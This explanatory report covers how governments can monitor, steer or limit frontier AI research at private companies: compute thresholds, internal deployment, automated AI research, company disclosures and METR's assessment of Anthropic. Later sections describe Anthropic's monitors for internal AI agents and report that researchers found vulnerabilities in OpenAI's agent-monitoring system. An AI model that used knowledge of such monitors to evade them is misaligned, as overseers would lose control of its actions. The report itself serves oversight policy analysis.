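# Governing the direction of AI research in private companies

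## What does it mean to govern the direction of AI research?

The direction of AI research is how researchers, computing power and money are divided among possible lines of work. A company might use most of its computing power to make its models better at writing software, cheaper to run, or easier to check for faults. Governing that direction means learning about such choices from outside the company, or influencing them. The question mainly concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the research that produces them, because a few private companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of this work.

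Governments were more involved in developing some earlier technologies. In the United States, a Defense Department agency set the research agenda for the network that became the internet, and universities built its foundations with public money. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, contrasts this history with AI, where private firms built the foundations for commercial ends. She argues that governments have lost influence over the technology and no longer know where it is going. She thinks the firms do not fully know either, because they enlarge their models and then observe what the models can do.

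### From idea to release

To develop a new model, researchers propose changes to the training method, the data or the model's design, and managers decide which proposals get staff and computing time. Outsiders see almost nothing of this process. A government could ask companies how they divide their budgets. It could also forbid a line of work or pay for work that companies would otherwise neglect.

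Researchers then test the promising ideas in experiments, many on small models, and this exploration takes most of the computing budget. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only 9.6% of that went to the final training of models it released. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that never left the company. An authority that examined only finished models would miss most of this activity, but it could require companies to report how much computing power each broad line of research receives.

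Next the company commits to one design and trains it at full size, often on tens of thousands of processors. A run this large is the easiest part of the research to detect. Companies plan it carefully and can estimate its size in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that the firms that rent out the processors can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model or its data. A government could therefore require companies to give notice or get permission before a run begins.

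Once the model works, the company's own staff usually get it first. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The internal version may lack the safeguards in the customer version, and it may have permissions that no customer gets, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. Outside users can't complain about it because they don't have access, and independent researchers can't test it. An authority could still require the company to report on it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that these reports cover what the model can do, how staff use it, what safety measures apply and who is responsible for it.

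The US government now intervenes most at the last stage, release. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can choose to give federal officials access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). By then the company has chosen its ideas and run its experiments, and it may already have used the model to start work on the next model.

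In practice the stages overlap. Kwon and Casper note that a company can adjust an internal system continuously, without the fixed versions that customers expect, so an inspector has no obvious time to examine it.

### Direction, speed and release

The direction of AI research is separate from its speed. A rule that halved the pace of all AI research could leave its direction unchanged, and a large grant for research on detecting faults in models could change the direction without slowing anything. Public debate often treats innovation as a single quantity. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling criticise European Union policy on these grounds. They argue that officials gave more attention to carrying out the path that established interests had chosen than to asking which path to follow. But when a company moves computing power into automating its own research, it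 changes direction now and may change speed later.

Research is also separate from release, although rules on release can affect research. Kim gives the example of genetically modified crops. In the 1990s governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to demonstrate their safety, and a firm has little reason to develop a crop it cannot sell. That pressure is probably weaker for AI. A model that writes a company's software and designs its experiments would keep much of its value to the company even if selling it were banned. Kwon and Casper add that competition gives companies reason to keep systems for internal use when they are too risky or too strategically important to expose.

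### Monitoring, steering and limits

Monitoring gives outsiders reliable information about research without controlling what the company studies. Steering uses money, purchasing, legal liability or shared facilities to change which research is worth doing, without banning any. A limit is a binding rule that forbids a line of research, caps it or requires permission for it.

In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended measures of all these kinds, none of which is yet law. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists them. One would monitor research by requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Another would steer research by funding CalCompute, a public cloud-computing initiative, through a surcharge on the fees that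 AI companies pay their auditors. Cheap access to computers lets people outside the large companies pursue research that those companies pass over. A third would allow the state to limit the use of AI to design AI. The governor's announcement, carried in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), describes this as a power to cap development in which a model can design its own successor without human input.

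These measures require different amounts of knowledge. Officials can collect figures on computing power without deciding which research is dangerous, but they have to decide that before they can write a sensible cap. They also cannot enforce a cap on something nobody measures, so most limits depend on some monitoring.

### Training compute and the 10^26 threshold

Legislators must specify which models and companies a law covers. Most frontier AI laws do this using training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a processor's speed.

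Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI processor that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10,000 of these processors would take about a year to perform 10^26 FLOP. A real training run would need several times as many, because processors run below full speed for much of the training. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing would cost roughly $70 million for 10^26 FLOP and $7 million for 10^25, at rental prices they considered optimistic.

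The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model that large. The threshold was above the frontier at the time, where new models might have abilities that nobody could predict. The EU chose 10^25, which already covered several models. California, New York and Illinois have all adopted 10^26, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

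Compute appeals to regulators because it is easy to calculate, hard to reduce without making the model worse, and known before training starts. A compute threshold also exempts small developers, who cannot afford training runs of this size. But compute is only indirectly related to risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risk, but each of these links is loose. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should serve only as a first filter, and that direct tests of a model's abilities should then determine what safety measures it needs.

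A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reported two publicly available models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. The leading models now use around 10^27 FLOP. In November 2026, the former White House adviser David Sacks objected that a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers whose systems are far from the frontier (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). A threshold can also miss more capable models, because a better model does not always need a larger training run. Epoch AI, a research group, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5.

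The threshold's main weakness for governing research is that it counts only the training of one model and leaves out the experiments behind it. It can help identify a company that deserves attention, but not what that company is studying.

### Automated AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, build and test new AI systems. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) arrange this work as a ladder. Software engineering is at the bottom, followed by running experiments, proposing ideas, and setting the strategy for a whole research programme. One participant, an employee of a frontier company, described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand simulated environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

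Definitions vary, and a law would have to choose among them. Toner and colleagues include any use of AI that accelerates AI research, so a limit based on their definition would cover an engineer's coding assistant. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, reserve the related term "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, so a limit based on that definition might cover nothing until AI research no longer needed people.

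How much automation would speed up research depends on what remains for people to do. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, if machines do a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. With 90% of the work automated, even infinitely fast machines would make research only ten times faster, because people would still do the remaining tenth at their old pace. Some workshop participants expected such bottlenecks to last. Others expected AI systems to take over the remaining tasks, so that each generation of models would build the next one faster. A third possibility is that research becomes fully automated but progress still levels off, because each further improvement needs too much computing power. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence gathered in advance will settle the disagreement, since each side can explain away results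 that seem to favour the other.

They give two reasons for concern that do not depend on the most extreme forecast. As AI systems did more of the research, people would understand less of it and have less time to respond to what it produced.

Automation makes the research stage matter more. When people did all the research, an unreleased model had little effect on anyone outside the company. But a model that helps build its successors affects the public through them, even if the company never releases it. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of release because decisions about internal use today help determine which public systems exist later, and when.

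### The Collingridge dilemma

The case for acting at the research stage faces a difficulty that David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can still change a technology's course while it is young, he wrote, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify the effort. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

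Collingridge's example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers could have changed its design easily, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, too many other things depended on the car. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone who knows nothing about the future cannot tell how much to spend on it. He also thinks Collingridge's dilemma overstates our ignorance, since people in 1990 could say a good deal about the effects of the electric car.

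Singer and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" in AI policy: rules may entrench ineffective measures if made too early and leave the public exposed if made too late. They see California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as a partial solution because it requires companies to produce evidence that later rules can draw on. Croy's objection applies here as well, since legislators still need a rough idea of the possible harm to judge how much monitoring is worth paying for. But unlike the car makers of 1908, an AI company that uses a model internally for months may learn about its dangers while changes are still easy to make, and the public would not have that knowledge.

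### Unregulated and unmonitored research

AI research is unregulated if no binding rule applies to it, and unmonitored if no outsider receives reliable information about it. People often use the two words as if they meant the same thing.

Research can be regulated and still poorly monitored. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). But Kwon and Casper found in January 2026 that the state receives these summaries without the underlying test data, and that the law provides no way to verify them independently.

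Monitoring can also be voluntary. Federal officials monitor a model when they examine it under the June 2026 order, but no rule requires the company to hand over the model, and the company can stop taking part.

A duty to disclose is a regulation, so anyone who claims that AI research is unregulated needs to say which aspect of it they mean. A company may face binding rules on what it reports and how it handles accidents and still be free to study whatever it likes.

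## How much frontier AI research is done by private companies?

The more AI research companies do, the more their freedom to choose what to study matters. Nobody measures their share directly, because outsiders cannot see most of the work. Analysts instead track finished models, processors, investment, and the jobs that new researchers take. By these measures, companies do most frontier research, with a very wide lead in models and a smaller one in new researchers. Universities still write most of the published papers.

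### The shift from universities to companies

Universities released most significant machine-learning models until 2014, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *2023 AI Index Report*. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that companies built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. On 20 standard tests of AI performance, companies had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020, counting models they built with university partners. Companies' presence at leading conferences grew more slowly, from 22% of papers in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

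Computing power probably explains much of the difference. A university group can write a good paper on a modest budget, but it can't train a very large model. In 2021, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones.

In many fields, universities do most of the basic research and companies turn it into products. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, by Ahmed and colleagues, argues that a few companies have begun to erase this division in AI because they have more data, computing power and skilled staff. It gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers developed in 2017 and companies put to use almost immediately. If the same work is both basic research and part of a product, companies that dominate the applied side can also influence what basic research gets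 done. In drug development, by contrast, companies have paid for roughly half of the research in recent decades, and governments and nonprofits for the other half.

### Notable models

The most common evidence for private dominance is a count of "notable" models. In 2025 companies produced 87 of 95 such models, or 91.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Universities produced one on their own and five in partnership with companies. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11, together more than 40% of the list.

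The list comes from Epoch AI, whose staff choose the models by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or attracting many citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census of AI models.

The list counts each model once, whether it cost a few thousand dollars or a few hundred million. It leaves out unannounced models and the experiments behind announced ones, which Denain and Wu found take most of a developer's research computing. It also leaves out university research that produces something other than a model, such as a proof or a new way of testing for faults. The 91.6% is therefore good evidence about who builds leading models, but weaker evidence about who does AI research in general.

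Stanford HAI has published two sets of country totals for notable AI models in 2025. Its report lists 50 from the United States and 30 from China, while the web page for the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), gives 59 and 35 without explaining the change. The most likely cause is that the web page uses a later copy of Epoch AI's data. The report used the list as it stood on 12 February 2026, and according to a footnote, Epoch AI keeps adding both new and old models. The web page also gives a different estimate of water use, which suggests that someone revised it after the report came out. The American total is about 1.7 times the Chinese one in both versions, so the discrepancy hardly affects the comparison.

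### Computing power

The common claim that companies own about 80% of the world's AI computing power comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses public sources to identify large AI machines and classifies each by its owner. Machines owned by companies count as private, and those owned by governments or universities count as public. Machines with both kinds of owner count as mixed, as do private projects that got more than a quarter of their money from a government. Companies' share of the total computing power rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in early 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%.

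These shares cover the machines the researchers could find, which held only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true private share in 2025 was probably higher than 80%.

Governments also used to own the largest machines. Pilz and colleagues list the leading system at several dates, with hardware costs in 2025 dollars:

| Date | Leading AI supercomputer | Owner | AI chips | Hardware cost |
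|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | Oak Ridge National Laboratory (US government) | 28,000 | $200 million |
| June 2022 | Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory (US government) | 38,000 | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 25,000 | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | $7 billion |

The government supercomputer Summit served many branches of science. In the early 2020s, companies showed that large AI models could make money. This attracted investment in bigger machines, which produced better models and more investment. Public computing power grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year, but Epoch AI found that private computing power grew by a factor of 2.7.

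A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, is based on chip sales instead of known machines, so it covers much more of the world's AI computing power. By this estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of that power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

The companies that own AI chips are not always the ones using them for frontier research. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so Microsoft's and Amazon's totals include much of the computing power these two labs use for their models. Google divides its chips among its AI lab, its other products and its cloud customers. Universities can rent from the same clouds if they have the money. Nobody outside these companies knows what share of the chips is used for frontier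 research at any given time.

### New AI researchers

The claim that about 70% of new AI PhDs go to companies has two common sources. Ahmed and colleagues reported almost 70% for 2020, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* gave 70.7% for 2022, up from 40.9% in 2011. Both figures match data from the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association asks North American university departments where their graduates went.

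The 70% figure is now out of date. By 2024 the share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry had fallen to 62.75%, while the share taking academic jobs had risen from 20% to 31.59%, according to the education chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index. The industry share fell because universities hired more. The number of graduates who took academic jobs rose from 79 in 2022 to 145 in 2024, while the number companies hired barely changed, from 280 to 288.

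Among computing PhDs of all kinds whose outcomes were known, CRA found that 61.7% went to industry in 2025. Departments did not know the outcomes of 578 of the 2,093 graduates. On average, 73% of US institutions respond to CRA's survey, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

A separate US government survey gives a similar share, but the figure depends heavily on which graduates are counted. NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients* reports that 63% of the 2024 graduates with definite jobs were going to industry. But only 56.5% of graduates had definite jobs. Another 19.6% had postdoctoral positions, which the survey counts separately, and 22% were still looking for work or further study. So about 36% of all graduates had a definite job in industry (0.565 × 0.63).

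None of these surveys separates frontier developers from banks, chip makers or small software firms. They also leave out PhDs from Chinese and European universities. They are evidence that universities compete with companies for researchers, but weaker evidence of how many researchers work on frontier models.

### Public and private budgets

Companies' lead looks even larger in investment figures, but these measure research less well. The AI Index put corporate investment in AI worldwide at $581.7 billion in 2025, up 130% in a year. Quartz, citing the same index, reported that private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States and $12.4 billion into AI in China. Some of this money pays for research, but it also pays for data centres, takeovers and companies that build products on other firms' models.

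Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. By comparison, the US public body that examines its models has a budget of roughly $10 million a year. That body is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was renamed in autumn 2026 and now uses the abbreviation CAISSI.

- $5 billion ÷ $10 million = 500, so OpenAI spent about 500 times CAISI's annual budget.
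- A year has 8,760 hours, and 8,760 ÷ 500 = 17.5.
- OpenAI therefore spent CAISI's annual budget on research computing about every 17.5 hours.

The comparison understates the gap, because CAISI's $10 million has to cover salaries and the OpenAI figure excludes them. But a testing centre does not need to spend as much as a developer, since testing a model costs far less than inventing and training one. A budget this size can pay for tests of finished models but not for an independent attempt to repeat a frontier company's research.

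In 2023 the British government gave £100 million in start-up funding to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, Britain's equivalent of CAISI. Although this was not an annual budget, it was more than ten times what CAISI gets in a year.

Governments spend large sums on computers for researchers, but companies spend far more. JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany, has 23,536 advanced Nvidia chips, while xAI's first Colossus machine has 200,000, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). Pilz and colleagues reported that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and Amazon's cloud division more than $100 billion. They projected that the hardware for the largest single machine would cost about $14 billion by June 2026.

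The European Union hopes to narrow the gap with five "gigafactories", each with at least the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A €20 billion fund would cover about a third of the capital cost, according to interface, a European think tank. At that minimum size, the five sites would together equal 500,000 H100s, or about 3% of the equivalent of 17.1 million that the world had at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. They would let more European researchers and start-ups train large models but would not make the public sector a rival to the biggest companies.

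### Papers, state money and open models

Published research is the best evidence that private companies don't dominate AI research. Universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI. Companies also produced six of that year's 100 most-cited papers, down from 19 in 2022. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) had noted that papers with company authors attracted about twice as many citations as others.

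Academic research may have become more important, or companies may now publish less of their best work. The second explanation seems more likely, because companies' share of notable models kept rising while the leading developers stopped disclosing basic facts about how they train them. The 2024 ranking may also change as newer papers gather citations. A count of papers gives the same weight to a short theoretical result and a report on a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Universities do a great deal of AI research, but much of it does not need a frontier model.

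Public and private AI research are harder to separate in China. Chinese authors contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, against 46 for American authors, and government institutions produced 25.1% of Chinese AI publications. China's leading models mostly come from companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, but Chinese AI companies get some of their money from the state. Quartz reports an estimate that government investment funds have put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000. Spread evenly, that would be about $7 billion a year, more than half of the $12.4 billion of private investment in 2025. Spending probably rose over time, so the recent annual figures may be higher. A firm can therefore appear as private in the model counts even if the state has funded part of its growth and has some influence over its plans.

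Open-weight models let people outside a company study and modify its work. The company releases the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. This spreads later research more widely, but the company has already decided what to build. Outsiders also rarely get everything they need to repeat the work. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came without their training code and only four had fully open-source code.

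One smaller organisation, the American nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, developed Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which Stanford HAI describes as comparable on several tests to xAI's Grok 4, a model nearly 90 times larger. The comparison is generous on at least one of these tests, a 2025 mathematics exam, where the report's own chart shows Olmo 3 scoring 78.1% and the four commercial models scoring more than 90%. Olmo's developers achieved these results by choosing their training data carefully, a line of research that does not require the largest computers.

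Government contracts give the state some influence over private AI research but fund little of it. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For OpenAI, $200 million would equal 4% of what it spent on research computing in 2024. A government that buys AI systems can ask for features, as any large customer can, but the company still decides what to study.

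## What can governments and the public see of this research?

Companies choose most of what outsiders learn about frontier research. Compared with 2020, they publish less about their methods and more about their models' risks, and Anthropic now reports how much of its research is done by AI. Outsiders can check very little of this. In 2026 an independent group spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the public version of the group's report.

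### What companies used to publish

In 2020 a specialist could learn roughly how to build GPT-3, then the leading language model, from OpenAI's paper. The paper gave the model's size (175 billion parameters, or weights), its layout, its training settings and the sources of its text. The model was trained on 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, 60% of them from a filtered copy of the public web. OpenAI also reported the training compute, about 3.1 × 10^23 operations (FLOP). Readers could check that figure, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23.

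DeepMind, Google's AI lab, published something more useful to its rivals in 2022. This was a scaling law, a formula that predicts how good a model will be from its size and the amount of training data. DeepMind's researchers trained more than 400 models and fitted the results to an equation:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, A and B are constants, which the paper also gave. The two exponents are similar, so a developer with more computing power should increase the model's size and its data at about the same rate. Most developers had been enlarging their models much faster than their data. To test the rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed an earlier DeepMind model that was four times its size and had used the same amount of computing power.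 Any competitor could read the paper and change its research plans.

Companies soon became more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Both reasons are plausible, since competitors and people who intend harm can both copy a training recipe. But outsiders can't tell which reason matters more in a given case, because secrecy for safety also protects a company's lead.

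Companies still publish a lot about testing and risk. Anthropic's second risk report, covering February to July 2026, is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Documents like this help readers judge whether a model is dangerous, but they contain much less about how the company made the model or what it plans to study next.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

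Researchers at Stanford and other universities measure how much AI companies disclose with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They check each company's flagship model against 100 yes-or-no indicators and give one point for each that the company satisfies with public information. In the first edition, 32 indicators covered what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 33 covered the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 35 covered its distribution and use. Companies get points for disclosure, not good conduct, so one that reported very high energy use would still get the point for energy.

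The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Much of the increase came from a change in the scoring process. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and each company revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the average score fell to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

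The fall probably exaggerates how much companies changed, because the researchers revised the indicators and assessed some companies for the first time, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. But training data and training compute, which the index has covered from the start, were among the subjects companies disclosed least about in 2025. Even a perfect score would leave much of a company's research hidden, because the index mainly covers finished models.

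### Unreleased models

A developer's best model is often unavailable to anyone outside the company. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it to the public. The delay had little effect on OpenAI's other research because GPT-4 could do very little research itself.

Anthropic's unreleased models in 2026 were much more useful to its researchers. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, learned of three, which it called Models 2, 3 and 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. All three were still unreleased when METR published its findings on 5 November, so Model 2 had been finished for at least three months. Anthropic's staff were already using their most capable internal model to build its successors.

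The gap also affects outsiders' estimates of how fast AI is improving. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document Anthropic published with the model, put the recent acceleration at 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR's figure was 1.9, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that it had included newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

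A long gap between finishing a model and releasing it is not in itself a sign of bad conduct, because the company may be using the time to test the model. But outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is testing an unreleased model, using it for research or both.

### The disclosures of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much AI was contributing to its research and development. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from start to finish after a high-level prompt, with human oversight. By August, 26% of the measured work had reached this level, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

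In ordinary English, someone who leads research decides what to study. Anthropic's definition requires much less, since a person still sets the task and supervises it. The company said that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area it measured.

Anthropic also described how it monitors its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform. One monitoring system checks each action before the agent takes it. That month, it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers.

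Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during a week in July went to safety work. For research done by AI, the share was about 12%. Anthropic called these estimates conservative and noted that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. Few companies publish anything comparable, but the estimates cover only one week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety work.

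Nobody outside Anthropic could check the 26% figure, because that would require the list of tasks, the weight given to each and the evidence that Claude could do them. The figure covers only measured work. If the tasks that are easiest to measure are also the easiest to automate, the share for all of Anthropic's research would be lower. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

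OpenAI's disclosure that month instead described six incidents. Outsiders could read the company's account of each one, but they could not independently find out how many others had occurred or whether OpenAI had missed any. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents.

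### METR's access to Anthropic

The most detailed outside examination of a frontier company's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited METR to conduct the assessment. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

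METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and what might stop it. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and software efficiency, figures on staff numbers and the amount of code written, and internal surveys. METR's staff also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Two Anthropic experts on measuring the acceleration met them often and did analysis for them.

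This was far more than outsiders normally see, but METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused to provide relevant data in a few cases.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate very uncertain and said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

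The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, again with considerable uncertainty, and thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Employees said that AI mostly assisted them and rarely made fully autonomous contributions. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

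The factor of two depends on how analysts read the test scores. Lorica reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models might have been less closely tuned to the tests.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who also arrives at 1.4. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. If Mythos was a single jump, the underlying rate of progress rose less. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main one Anthropic had allowed it to publish. He may well be right, but the public cannot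 examine the evidence he means.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Tests favour work with clear answers, so they may exaggerate progress on messier research. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But if AI takes over more research tasks, progress could soon be faster than the current rate suggests. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in computing power, data or new methods that would halt progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment. The public evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated is fairly good. It is weaker on exactly how much it accelerated, and weaker still on how much AI contributed, because Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning on that point.

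### What Anthropic redacted

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could still disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed description of what data METR had seen.

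Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the redactions more fully in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would help others go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

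This argument has some force, since DeepMind's scaling law helped its competitors in just this way. But it justifies keeping research methods from competitors, not from a government office that could keep them secret. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

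Other researchers try to infer the missing information from what is public. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's statement that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, so research output need not have grown as much. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

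Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's factor of two. She also works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. Her calculation goes as follows:

- A model's abilities depend on training compute and on how efficiently the software uses it. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If total progress doubles and computing power grows as before, software has to supply 1.5 units a year instead of 0.5, or three times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
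- Better software comes from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so two to three times the progress needs four to nine times the labour.
- Discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about ten times the labour.

Her result is close to the 12 times that employees reported, but this agreement is weak evidence because METR put little weight on the polls. Each step also depends on an assumption that Anthropic's private data could help to test.

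### The August risk report and Anthropic's own threshold

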